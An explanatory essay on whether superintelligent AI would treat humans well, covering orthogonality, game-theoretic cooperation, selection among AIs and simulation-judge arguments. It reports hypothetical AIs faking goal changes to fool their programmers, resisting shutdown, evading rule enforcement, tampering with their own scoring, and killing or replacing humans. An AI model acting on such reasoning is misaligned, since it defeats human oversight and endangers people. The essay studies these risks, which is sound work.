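Perhaps a superintelligence would give weight to other people's goals simply because it understood ethics better than we do. Müller and Cannon, whose argument Häggström sets out, think Bostrom's warnings overlook this. A superintelligence would by definition be better than humans in virtually every domain, including ethical reasoning. Humans can reflect on their goals, so it could too. Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent Go player that works out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They see no reason why it could work this out but not realise that killing everyone would be bad.

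Häggström replies that the answer depends on what "bad" means. If it means winning fewer games of Go, the claim is false, and a superintelligence would be good at rejecting false claims. If it means breaking the Ten Commandments, the machine can accept the claim as true and carry on, because its only goal is to win at Go.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung gives a similar answer. The orthogonality thesis leaves open how intelligence is related to moral reasoning. A paperclip maximiser might write the best ethics papers in the world but have no motive to follow their advice, because doing so would rarely produce more paperclips. It could reconsider its goal, but changing it would usually be a mistake by the standard of that goal.

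People do change their goals after reflection, as Scrooge did, so Dung has to explain why a machine might not. He suggests that the human equivalent of a final goal may be a basic drive, such as to eat or breathe, which people don't revise by thinking about ethics. He also argues that humans and machines may differ, since training fixes the goals of many current AI systems through a process independent of their reasoning.

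Peter Railton's argument is harder to dismiss. He cites evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths and suggests that people learn to respond to the moral features of a situation together with its other features. If the same is true of AI, developers might be unable to remove a system's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. Railton claims only that becoming very capable might normally make a system moral, not that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

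Dung again replies to Railton that an agent can have moral ability without moral motivation. This is convincing if "responding" to moral features means noticing them. But if it means acting on them, Railton is making an empirical claim about how minds develop, which the distinction between ability and motivation can't refute. Dung's evidence from AI is more relevant. Developers can train systems to excel at maximising almost any reward, including meaningless ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this earned points. But Dung leaves open whether developers could use almost any reward to train a superintelligence, whose abilities would be much wider. If they couldn't, high capability would put some limits on a system's goals.

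Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without being motivated to avoid it. About 41% of the specialists in a 2020 survey of philosophers accepted or leaned towards a view of this kind, called moral internalism. Even if internalism is true, a superintelligence that can say which acts are wrong might still do them. Dung points out that if a machine said "killing is wrong" and then killed everyone, internalists would simply say that it had never made a genuine moral judgement.

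Petersen's argument partly avoids Dung's objection. Dung assumes a machine that uses a settled final goal to judge whether moral conclusions are worth following, whereas Petersen's machine is still working out what its goal is. But Petersen's machine needs some standard for deciding when it has got the goal right, and Dung's objection applies to that standard. Knowledge of ethics will help the machine meet the standard if it is what people would want on reflection, but will make no difference if it is the shape of a sample paperclip.

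### Selfish agents that expect to be copied

So far, the machine's goal has concerned something outside itself. An agent that wants things for itself is more like the person Sidgwick had in mind, and copying affects it differently. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai asks how one could design such an agent at all.

Dai describes three designs. An agent might value only what it perceives, like AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent. It might have a fixed goal that contains a detailed description of the agent itself. Or it might start out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. He argues that only the second agent would have no reason to rewrite itself.

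His clearest example is an agent that values only its own pleasure and is about to be copied. Afterwards, one copy will have to choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the agent wants the chooser to give the other copy the 2 units. If it thinks it is equally likely to become either copy, it expects 1 unit (0.5 × 2) from that choice, but only half a unit if the chooser takes the 1 unit for itself. After the copying, though, the chooser feels only its own pleasure, so it takes the 1 unit.

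The agent before copying therefore disagrees with its later copies, much as the hyperbolic discounter on day 0 disagrees with itself on day 10. If the agent can foresee this, it has a reason to change its values before it is copied. The smallest change that solves the problem is to make each copy value the other's pleasure as much as its own.

This problem doesn't affect the paperclip maximiser, because "make paperclips" remains the same goal when copied into another agent, whereas the "me" in "benefit me" then refers to someone else. One commenter on Dai's post compared copying "benefit me" to moving a number that marks a position in one computer's files to another computer, where it points to different data.

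The change does not help outsiders. Suppose the copy had to choose between 1 unit for itself and 100 for a stranger. The original agent and the copy would both want the copy to take the 1 unit, so there is no disagreement to remove.

| Choice offered to one copy | What the agent wants before copying | What an unchanged copy takes | What a changed copy takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for itself or 2 for the other copy | 2 for the other copy | 1 for itself | 2 for the other copy |
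| 1 for itself or 100 for a stranger | 1 for itself | 1 for itself | 1 for itself |

This is the best case for step 3 so far, because a purely self-interested agent becomes impartial for reasons it already accepts. But it becomes impartial only between its copies, and only if it expects to be copied. An agent copied without warning has no reason to become impartial, because each copy is now better off looking after itself. Impartiality between copies may even be bad for humans, because a thousand copies that no longer compete with one another could find it easier to act together against people.

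Dai mentions one way a selfish agent might become more widely impartial. An AI designed to start by caring about everyone and to narrow its concern with each observation would freeze its values as they are now, because that is the best way to serve them. A person might instead decide that the narrowing had been a mistake and try to undo it. If he restored the values he had before his first observation, he would no longer be selfish. But he would need some standard by which the narrowing was a mistake, and his current selfish values don't provide one. Dai doesn't know whether people should freeze their values or restore their earlier ones.

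Selection could also remove any concern agents had for others. A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* imagined agents with random preferences that could each spend effort to raise or lower anyone's chances of survival. He expected most of the survivors to be agents that had helped themselves, along with a few small groups whose members had helped one another. He thought even those groups would break up if their members couldn't be sure whom they were helping. Exact copies of an agent might recognise one another more easily, but humans would not be among those copies.

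## Many agents in competition: does selection favour cooperation?

An agent doesn't have to care about others to treat them well. A shopkeeper who wants only money will still give honest change if customers who catch him cheating go elsewhere. If competition reliably rewards fair dealing, the optimistic argument doesn't depend on agents being impartial, because selection by outcomes would leave mostly agents that cooperate, whatever their goals.

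In *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* (2008), the AI researcher Mark Waser claims that ethics is an attractor of intelligent behaviour. An attractor is a state that a system moves towards from nearby states and then stays in, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. In *Ethics as an Attractor* (2008), another AI researcher, Ben Goertzel, explains that on this view societies without some norm of cooperation are unlikely to survive unless they adopt one, and a new society will probably develop one as it grows. He adds that there may be other attractors, so a society that starts far from ethics might settle into something worse.

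Goertzel defines ethics as a code that an agent can choose whether to adopt, and that leads it to benefit others in ways it knows it otherwise wouldn't. By that definition, a shopkeeper who gives honest change because it makes him money isn't ethical. Competition might therefore produce many agents that are honest out of self-interest without producing any that are ethical. That could be enough for human safety, provided that honesty continues to benefit the agents.

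### Axelrod's tournaments

The best-known evidence that cooperation can win a competition comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows what the first agent gets.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, an agent scores more by defecting, whatever its partner does. Two self-interested agents will therefore both defect and score 1 each, although they could have scored 3 each by cooperating.

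In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs that would play this game against one another. According to *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021), he received 14 entries and had them play matches of 200 rounds. The winner was Tit for Tat, submitted by the mathematician and psychologist Anatol Rapoport, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, and Tit for Tat won again. People concluded that a good strategy should never defect first, but should retaliate, forgive, and be easy for others to understand.

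Tit for Tat can never outscore its partner within a match, because it only defects in response to a defection. It wins tournaments by getting many partners to cooperate, so its success depends on which other programs have entered. If one Tit for Tat program faces 13 programs that always defect, it loses the first round of every match and finishes last, with 2,587 points to their 2,604. If there are two Tit for Tat programs and 12 defectors, the two cooperate with each other throughout their match, and each finishes with 2,988 points to the defectors' 2,608. This fits Goertzel's description of an attractor quite well, because cooperation can spread from a small group but not from a single cooperator.

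*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) tested how far Axelrod's result depended on his entrants by restoring the surviving Fortran programs and replaying the contest. Tit for Tat won again, and the successful programs still tended to be cooperative, responsive to defection and forgiving. But the original field especially favoured Tit for Tat, and newer strategies have trouble beating it when the original entries make up most of the field. The tournaments are good evidence that reciprocity can succeed among programs like those, but weaker evidence about AI agents in general.

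*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, a 2026 forum essay, extends the optimistic view to superintelligence. It describes cooperation as the stable state of complex adaptive systems and defection as a disease. It likens a paperclip maximiser to a cancer cell, which stops cooperating with the body and multiplies for its own sake. It argues that a mind able to foresee every consequence of defecting, including the collapse of systems it depends on, would see that cooperation was the only rational choice. The author would reconsider if experiments showed that more intelligent artificial systems defect more. Researchers can look for this pattern in games between language models.

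### How patience supports cooperation

Foresight supports cooperation in the repeated game under a condition we can calculate. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ. The partner follows a policy of permanent retaliation, which means it cooperates until the agent defects and then defects in every later round.

An agent that always cooperates gets 3 in every round. An agent that defects gets 5 once and then 1 a round for as long as the game lasts. To compare the two, we can take an average in which the current round has a weight of 1 − δ and all the later rounds together have a weight of δ. Defecting is then worth 5(1 − δ) + 1δ, or 5 − 4δ, and cooperating is worth 3. Cooperation is at least as good when

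δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The top of the fraction is what the agent gains by defecting, and the bottom is the difference between the temptation and the punishment. If the game has at least an even chance of continuing, a completely selfish agent will keep cooperating. Sustaining cooperation with a forgiving partner requires more patience. An agent facing Tit for Tat could alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 5, then 0, then 5 again, which beats steady cooperation unless δ is at least two thirds.

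The same formula applies to an agent that discounts the future, with δ as the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one. The agent that halves a reward's value for each day of delay has a δ of 0.5 if it is certain to play one round a day, so it is just patient enough to cooperate with a partner who retaliates permanently. A temporally neutral agent cooperates easily unless the game is likely to end soon.

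In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó had volunteers play prisoner's dilemmas in a laboratory, with chance deciding whether there would be another round. When another round was more likely, the volunteers behaved significantly less opportunistically, and the effect closely matched what the formula predicts. So prudence can give agents a reason to cooperate even if they care only about themselves.

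### Partners that an agent can remove

The calculation assumes that the partner will still be there to retaliate. Suppose instead that defecting removes the partner for good. The agent gets 5 in the current round, and then 4 in every later round because it has the partner's resources to itself. On average, this is worth 5(1 − δ) + 4δ, or 5 − δ. Since δ is below 1, that is always more than 4, while cooperation is worth 3, so the agent does better by removing its partner, however patient it is.

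Whether patience makes the agent cooperate depends on how much it can get on its own. If it could get only 2 a round without the partner, it would cooperate whenever δ was at least two thirds. If it could get 3 or more, no amount of patience would make it cooperate. Long-term prudence therefore supports cooperation only with partners who can retaliate, or whose continued help is worth more than replacing them. Humans currently meet both conditions, because we can switch AI systems off and we run the power stations and chip factories they need. We might no longer meet either condition for an AI with robots that could do the same work.

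Patience can even cause the agent to attack its partner. The next table gives total expected payoffs over the game. In the last column, the agent must also spend 10 units on fighting before it can remove its partner.

| δ | Cooperate | Defect against permanent retaliation | Remove the partner for free | Remove the partner at a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 9 | −1 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 | 21 | 11 |
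| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 41 | 31 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 104 | 401 | 391 |

When removal costs 10, the agents with a δ of 0.5 or 0.8 keep the peace, because they don't care enough about the later rounds to pay for a war. The agents with a δ of 0.9 or 0.99 attack. (The table leaves out the chance that the attack fails, which an AI choosing between a deal and an attack would also have to consider.)

Economists have found the same effect in models of war. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) showed that two sides in a lasting conflict may waste more when they value the future more. The waste also rises when they start with more resources, when those resources can grow faster, and when fighting is more effective. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) explains how war can break out even when both sides are rational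 and well informed. A settlement divides what is available today but gives up the chance of a permanent advantage, and an advantage today makes it easier to gain another tomorrow. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) tested this idea in the laboratory and found that conflict became more likely as the future became more important.

These findings are compatible with Dal Bó's, because his volunteers could defect against one another but couldn't gain a lasting advantage by doing so. Whether a patient agent is peaceful depends on whether its game offers such an advantage, and a very capable AI would have some ability to choose which game it plays.

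People who distrust each other can sometimes make a risky exchange safer by dividing it into smaller ones. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* recommends turning a single prisoner's dilemma into many small ones with an uncertain end, so that Tit for Tat, which copies the other player's last move, can work. Two smugglers, for example, might exchange a little gold for a little cash each week instead of exchanging everything in one night. AI systems and humans could also trade in instalments. But this doesn't protect against an attack that removes the partner, who could then no longer respond by withholding the next instalment.

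### Unequal partners

Goertzel raised a similar objection to Waser in 2008. He thought ethics might well be an attractor among agents with roughly equal abilities. In human societies, an oppressed class may eventually revolt because its members are as capable as their rulers. If one group were vastly more capable than another, he expected members of each group to treat one another ethically, but the stronger group to exploit the weaker. Nothing quite like this has happened among humans, who all have similar brains, but AIs could differ enormously from one another and from us.

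Waser replied in the comments that slavery was a counterexample. He argued that it ended because it was less profitable in the long run than ethical cooperation, and that the slaves' power to revolt had little to do with it. Goertzel answered that slaves had never been much less capable than their owners, despite what racists believed.

Both could be right about slavery. If a partner can't retaliate and keeps cooperating, the agent gets 5 a round by exploiting it and 3 by treating it fairly. For Waser's point to hold, a free partner must produce so much more than an oppressed one that the agent gains more from fairness than from exploitation. That is plausible when the partner is a person with skills and ideas of her own, but much less so when the stronger side can do everything she does at a lower cost.

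Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways intelligence might improve an agent's behaviour: giving it instrumental reasons to be kind, giving it a lasting benevolent disposition, or leading it to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged all three insufficient or unlikely in very intelligent AI unless people deliberately designed for them. Lincoln Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports Fox's view that instrumental kindness depends on others being able to monitor, punish and reward the agent, and that humans may not be able to do this with a superintelligence.

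The same problem affects the comparison with cancer in the 2026 essay. A tumour dies with its host because it can't live anywhere else, and the healthy cells around it share nearly all its genes. An AI that could maintain its own hardware wouldn't depend on humans in this way, and it would share no genes with us. The essay anticipates the objection that a capable agent might foresee the collapse of human systems and still prefer to control what was left. It answers that AIs descended from language models learn their values and knowledge together, from human writing, so they are unlikely to end up with a single alien goal. That may be true, but it's a claim about training data. If it's right, the AI would spare people because of the values it had learned, even when cooperation didn't benefit it.

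Waser later proposed a firmer basis for cooperation than an attractor. In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, he considers giving an AI moral emotions that it can modify no more easily than humans can modify theirs. Designers would then supply the motive to cooperate without having to rely on competition to produce it.

### AIs that change their goals to win trust

An AI might also give itself such a motive. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an AI may rewrite its own final goal so that others will treat it better. Bostrom allowed for this as an exception to the rule that agents protect their goals, and Miller and colleagues work out when to expect it. The AI must believe that the change will serve its old goal, it must care how others act towards it, and others must be able to see at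 least part of what it wants.

We can put numbers on one of their examples. Suppose a paperclip maximiser will gain 10 paperclips if Alice helps it, and it promises her a reward that will use up 3. Once she has helped, giving her the reward would only lose it paperclips, so it won't. Alice foresees this and refuses to help. But if the machine visibly changes its goal so that breaking a promise is as bad for it as losing 5 paperclips, Alice can trust it. She helps, it gives her the reward, and it ends up 7 paperclips better off. The machine changed its goal to get more paperclips, and as a result it now cares about keeping promises.

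In repeated dealings, the machine might rely on its reputation instead. Miller and colleagues point out that the ability to rewrite goals makes reputation less useful. An AI could cheat its partners and then regain their trust by altering itself, so the prospect of a bad reputation deters it less. Once everyone knows that an AI could make itself honest, its failure to do so will also look suspicious.

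An AI that changes itself to influence others doesn't always become nicer. If two AIs are negotiating over $100, one may gain by making itself hate any share below $80, since a flexible partner will probably give in. If both do this, they can't agree and both get nothing. Honesty can also be a disadvantage. Suppose an AI is defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the attacker doesn't know which it is, he raids the fields and the AI loses 10. If he knows it is weak, he destroys it and the AI loses 100. If he knows it is strong, he leaves and the AI loses nothing. An AI known to be capable of lying loses 10 every time, because the attacker doesn't believe its claims. An AI known to be unable to lie would announce a strong castle, so its silence reveals a weak one, and it loses 50 on average.

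Miller and colleagues open with a story that offers humans more hope, in which a paperclip maximiser is still weak enough for its programmers to turn it off. To reassure them, it gives part of the weight in its utility function to their welfare, and later a third to the flourishing of humanity. It considers merely pretending to change, but decides they would probably catch it. When it becomes strong enough to do whatever it likes, it no longer wants to turn people into paperclips.

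This is a kind of step 3, the move from prudence to impartiality, since an agent that cared only about paperclips comes to really care about people through prudent reasoning. But the programmers have to be able to read the machine's goals well enough to recognise a fake change while they can still turn it off. Judged by its original goal, the machine would have done best to fool them and take over later. It might even hide a mechanism to restore that goal, and in the story it spends a lot of effort checking whether its past self did so. An AI that quickly became more powerful than everyone else would not need to change its goal at all.

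Bargains between AIs can also leave them with goals very different from their original ones. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance by agreeing to value both products equally. They then meet a stronger AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and will go to war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, by their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks from working together are worth the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips, though each change to its goal was sensible when it agreed to it. It could have prevented this by refusing any later change that was bad by the standard of its original goal, but its allies would then have had less reason to trust it.

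Very fierce competition may leave almost nothing of the AIs' original goals. Suppose many AIs compete for resources they need to stay alive, all have the same technology, and any that falls slightly behind its neighbours dies. Each gives a share p of its utility function to being an attractive ally and keeps the rest for its original goals. If a higher p brings more resources, every AI has to raise p to keep up, until p is close to 1. They could agree on a limit, but each would be tempted to cheat. The same pressure would act on any concern for humans that an AI had adopted earlier. In the story, most of the surviving AIs end up giving a small weight to paperclips and to human welfare.

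Such AIs might converge on nearly the same utility function, though Miller and colleagues stress that this is only a possibility. For example, a mixture of aggressive and passive AIs could persist if the aggressive ones do well against passive ones but badly against one another. Convergence also wouldn't guarantee peace. Two AIs that want paperclips to exist can work together, but two AIs that each want to survive may conflict, like two passengers who want the last seat in a lifeboat.

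The argument challenges what Miller and colleagues call the strong orthogonality thesis, the claim that Bostrom's thesis holds in every environment. It does not challenge the weaker claim that nearly every combination of goal and intelligence could exist in some environment, such as one in which the AI has no equals. They write that "Nothing in our analysis weakens arguments concerning the risks of AGI." Competition may make AIs better partners for anyone whose opinion of them matters, but human opinions may stop mattering, which would put humans at risk.

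### Natural selection among AIs

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety expects competition to favour selfish AIs. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated. Individuals must vary, later generations must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these requires genes, and AI systems will vary because companies and armies want them for different purposes. New systems will resemble old ones because developers reuse data, designs and code, and some systems will win more users and imitators than others.

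By "selfish", Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Lions that kill other males' cubs have more offspring, so the tendency persists without any malice. In his main example of how this could happen with AI, some companies tell their systems never to break the law, and less responsible companies tell theirs not to get caught. Systems told not to get caught can do everything the others can, and sometimes more, so they will tend to make more money. An AI that is hard to switch off will likewise outlast one that is easy to switch off, and one way an AI can become hard to switch off is to persuade its operators that they can't do without it.

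Selection can favour AI systems that break rules even if breaking them gives only a small advantage. Suppose that 1% of AI systems break rules, and that this lets them spread 5% faster than the others in each generation. They will make up more than half of the population after about 94 generations. That takes almost eight years if a generation lasts a month, but about four days if it lasts an hour. Hendrycks thinks that AI generations could become very short, especially once AIs design their successors. He also concludes that it wouldn't be enough for some developers to build altruistic AI, because other developers' less altruistic systems would outcompete it.

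Hendrycks considers several mechanisms that make animals and people cooperate, and argues that they would leave humans out. Reciprocity requires that each side can benefit the other. People rarely cooperate with ravens, and a much more capable AI would have as little to gain from us. Kin selection favours help for relatives. Under the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads if the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by how closely the recipient and helper are related, exceeds the cost to the helper. Two exact copies of an AI have a relatedness of 1, so selection favours their helping each other whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Between an AI and a human, relatedness is effectively 0. Group selection favours groups whose members help one another, but it can make them vicious towards outsiders, as chimpanzees are towards other troops. An AI group that included humans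 would also have to compete with groups that didn't. Hendrycks therefore predicts, much as Goertzel does, that AIs would cooperate with one another but little with us.

Moral reasoning might not help either, even if it made AIs impartial. Suppose an AI concluded that everyone's pleasure counts equally and that it should create as much pleasure as possible. Hendrycks points out that it might then replace humans with digital minds that need less space and energy. This is a problem for step 4, because the AI would still give human interests the same weight as anyone else's. An impartial agent protects people only if its idea of fairness includes a right not to be replaced.

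The three conditions imply that selection will occur, but not which traits it will favour. Hendrycks's own example of evolution outside biology is the web browser. Chrome spread and Internet Explorer declined largely because users preferred a faster, more secure browser. Dog breeders have likewise selected for animals that get on with people. As long as humans decide which AI systems to copy, selection could favour systems that serve humans well.

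Hendrycks accepts that usefulness will spread, but notes that the appearance of usefulness will spread too, because people can select only for what they can observe. An AI that knows more than its users may succeed by telling them what they want to hear. But he defines selfishness so broadly that his conclusion sounds worse than it is. He says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless has often behaved selfishly, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, says the same of AI managers that lay off thousands of workers. That standard would also make a cash machine selfish for doing a bank teller's work. Selection may well already favour AIs that replace workers without favouring AIs that would kill them.

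The result also depends on enforcement. Suppose the rule-breaking systems in the example still spread 5% faster, but regulators find and withdraw a tenth of them in each generation. Their numbers then shrink by about 5.5% per generation relative to the law-abiding systems (1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945), and they gradually disappear. Selection now favours obedience, at least to rules that regulators can check. Hendrycks allows that worldwide coordination could thwart selection, and he recommends better training incentives, something like an artificial conscience, and institutions in which cooperative AIs restrain the others. All of these put selfish AIs at a disadvantage, as Tit for Tat does. They will work only while someone who cares about humans can still detect selfish AIs and punish them.

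### Would an AI that never evolved simply stop?

Hendrycks assumes that AIs will evolve. Menezes (2016) agrees that evolved superintelligences would be dangerous, but he thinks that those designed by humans would eventually do nothing. His example in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* is a program that solves a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles. Its score is 100 minus the number of moves it has made if the tiles are in order, and 0 minus that number if they aren't. It starts two moves from the solution, so its best possible score is 98. Menezes then lets the program change the scoring rule, so it can give itself an infinite score for any arrangement. Once it has done that, it has no reason to move another tile.

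He expects every designed superintelligence to find a trick like this, because by definition it can defeat any protection humans devise. Evolved systems are different because their implicit goal is to persist, and selection removes those that stop trying. He thinks many warnings about AI wrongly assume that any intelligent system will want to survive as animals do. But Omohundro's chess robot would resist being unplugged even though it has no wish to survive for its own sake.

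The puzzle program's choice depends on its goal. Under the original rule, changing the rule uses up a move and leaves the tiles out of order, so it scores −1. A program whose goal was to put the tiles in order would solve the puzzle and score 98. Only a program whose goal was to get the highest number by any means would tamper with the score. Miller and colleagues say that when an AI does this, people were mistaken about its goal, which was to raise a stored number all along.

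Even if Menezes is right that an AI would eventually become inactive, it could be dangerous before then. It could be more intelligent than humans but not intelligent enough to get past the protection around its utility function, and during that period it would pose the usual dangers. It might also start an evolutionary process of its own before becoming inactive. Menezes concludes that better protection makes a designed superintelligence more dangerous, because it stays active for longer.

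Developers would also be unlikely to keep an inactive system. A company that found its superintelligence doing nothing would switch it off and try other designs until one kept working. After enough attempts, the company would have selected for AIs that don't change their own goals.

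## The AI that may be watched: does uncertainty about stronger agents protect humans?

An AI that no longer needed or feared humans might still worry about stronger agents. Its world could be a computer simulation that someone is running to test how it treats people. If its world is real, it could later meet an alien civilisation, or another AI, that knows what it did to its makers. Since it can't rule out these possibilities, the argument goes, a prudent AI should treat weaker beings as it would want a stronger one to treat it.

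This is an attempt to reach step 4 without step 3. In repeated games, the threat of retaliation protects only partners who can strike back, but here the threat comes from a third party, so it could protect even helpless humans.

### Letters to a future AI

Several people have put the argument in letters addressed to AI systems. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces the idea to a 2007 message board post by Rolf Nelson. According to *Message to Any Future AI*, Nelson promised that if people ever built a friendly AI, it would simulate the rogue AI they might have built instead, and switch off that rogue AI if it destroyed the simulated humans. A real rogue AI then couldn't tell whether it was the simulated one. The weak point is that the AI has to believe both that people could have built a friendly AI and that Nelson would have kept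 his promise.

Miller, Häggström and colleagues (2023) wrote the best-known letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*. They assume that the AI neither loves nor hates people but could use their atoms for something else. They suggest that its creators may have hidden a trap in its code, or that aliens who have picked up Earth's radio signals may be watching. They add that future humans who enjoy historical strategy games might run vast numbers of simulations of the period when AI arrived, in which case an AI that seems to live in that period would probably be in one of them. They also suggest that the AI's descendants might be less inclined to destroy it if it had spared its own creators.

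An obvious objection is that a superintelligence would already have thought of all this, so Turchin addresses his message mainly to what he calls a "Young AI", one that has started to improve itself but isn't yet superintelligent. He puts the chance that such a message would make an unsafe AI safer at around 1%. Miller is more hopeful about the underlying argument. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, he estimates humanity's chance of survival at 10 to 40% and thinks it depends mostly on whether unaligned AIs see a practical benefit in preserving people. A capable AI should find the argument without a message if it is sound, and a message making an unsound argument could work only on an AI that was easy to fool.

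### What sparing humanity costs

Suppose an AI can get a billion units of resources, and sparing humanity would mean giving up 1 unit. If a judge catches it killing people, it loses everything.

| | No judge | A judge who protects humans |
|---|---|---|
| Spare humanity | 999,999,999 | 999,999,999 |
| Kill everyone | 1,000,000,000 | 0 |

If the chance of a judge is p, killing everyone yields an expected 1,000,000,000 × (1 − p) units. An agent that values every unit equally therefore spares humanity once p exceeds one in a billion.

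Turchin's own estimate of p is far above that. He thinks an AI should give at least a 50% chance to its being in a simulation, a 10% chance that such a simulation tests its behaviour, and a 10% chance that the test is about violence towards its creators. The product is 0.5%. He allows a millionth of the AI's resources for looking after people, so the risk is 5,000 times that share. The share of materials could be much smaller. At 10 tons of space station per person, a home for all of humanity would weigh about 100 billion tons, and the Earth weighs 60 billion times as much. Turchin's probabilities are guesses, but any one of them could be a thousand times too high and the risk would still exceed the millionth he allows.

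Caution adds little to the argument. The square-root agent, which refused the coin toss for paperclips, spares humanity once p exceeds one in two billion, close to the risk-neutral agent's threshold of one in a billion. If the argument works, it is because sparing people takes so little of the agent's resources. Temporal neutrality matters more, since the judge may take a long time to arrive. For the agent that halves a reward's value for each day of delay, losing everything in 30 days matters less than losing a billionth of it today.

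### What a judge would have to pay

In the table, an AI that passes the test keeps nearly a billion units. But a simulated AI never had them. It has only what the simulator lets it have, which may be nothing once the experiment ends. Turchin reports Donald Hobson's objection that an AI that cares only about the real world would act as if its world were real, because nothing it did in a simulation would matter to its goal.

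We can work out how large a reward the simulator would need to offer. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that the AI is in a simulation. Killing everyone saves it 1 unit if its world is real, which is worth 0.995 units on average. Sparing them earns the reward 0.5% of the time, so the reward must be worth more than 199 units. That is tiny compared with a billion, but a simulator who switches off every AI at the end of the test doesn't offer it. If the AI wants real paperclips, the reward must be real paperclips too.

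Turchin has two replies to Hobson. The first is that developers may test an AI in a simulation and release a copy into the real world only if the AI passes. This gives an AI good reason to behave well while it believes it is awaiting release, but not after it seems to have taken over the planet. The second is that an AI may also be judged by another agent in the real world. An alien AI that discovered what had happened on Earth could refuse to trade with the AI responsible.

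### The cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) calls the possible judges the "cosmic host", meaning whatever entity or group of entities has preferences and agreements that dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of advanced civilisations, superintelligences, simulators or gods. Bostrom thinks it probably exists, because there are several ways it could. We may be in a simulation, our universe may be infinite or immensely large, and there may be many universes.

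Bostrom suggests that the host may have norms, as clubs and countries do, and that newcomers would have both moral and prudential reasons to respect them. For example, a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment may have moral reason to leave the window open if everyone else wants it open, even if he is strong enough to close it against their wishes. Bostrom's advice is mainly for people, who he thinks should build a superintelligence that will be a good "cosmic citizen". He expects superintelligences to follow the norms anyway when they have prudential reasons to do so. When the reasons are purely moral, superintelligences might follow the norms only if they had moral motives.

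But Bostrom doesn't claim that the norms would favour humans. Suppose that attempts to align AI with human values usually fail in the same way and produce AIs with the same goal. If most of the host consists of such AIs, it may prefer that we fail too. If failures instead produce AIs with competing goals that all require endless resources, the host may prefer that we succeed, because human values are easier to satisfy. He observes that we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred.

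The forum post *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) describes several kinds of advanced civilisation that would make poor judges. Some might not care what happens elsewhere. Others might hide because they expect contact to lead to war, or lie dormant for billions of years until the universe is cold enough for more efficient computing. The post also distinguishes norms, which persist because many parties expect one another to comply, from rules that a stronger party imposes with almost no effort. An AI that expected only imposed rules might conclude that the strong can treat the weak however they like.

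A judge might even punish an AI for sparing humanity. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation* is a letter to a simulator that values only paperclips. If such a simulator were testing AIs, it might prefer those that used no metal on people. Let q be the chance that the AI faces a judge of this kind, and suppose it then loses everything if it has spared humanity. The AI spares humanity only if p − q exceeds one in a billion. If both chances are 0.5%, they cancel out, and the AI kills everyone to save the 1 unit.

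That single unit would matter only if p and q were almost equal. If p is 0.5% and q is 0.4%, the difference in expected value is still a million units. The AI's choice therefore depends almost entirely on which kind of judge it considers more likely. Simulators who recreate human history are probably descended from humans or interested in them, which somewhat favours mercy. Turchin adds that an AI that spares people can still kill them later, whereas one that kills them may be unable to bring them back. This gives the AI a reason to wait for better evidence about the judges, but only as long as it expects to find some.

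### When the doubt ends

One reader answered *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* in the role of an AI that wants only to make meaningless squiggles. This AI said it would probably keep people around while it worked out its strategy, but warned, "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long". Bostrom makes a similar point about the cosmic host. Some prudential reasons for following its norms depend on particular kinds of uncertainty that a better-informed civilisation may no longer have. He compares this to people choosing rules before they know what position they will occupy. Their self-interest may agree with morality until they find out.

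To make the doubt permanent, Turchin asks developers to nest simulations and choose the number of levels at random, so that an AI that broke out of one could never be sure it had reached the real world. A simulator could also deceive the AI about its age and abilities, so even an AI that believed it ran a galaxy might be a small program in a test. This deception would be hard to sustain, because the more capable the AI believed itself to be, the more convincing its surroundings would have to be and the more computing power the test would need.

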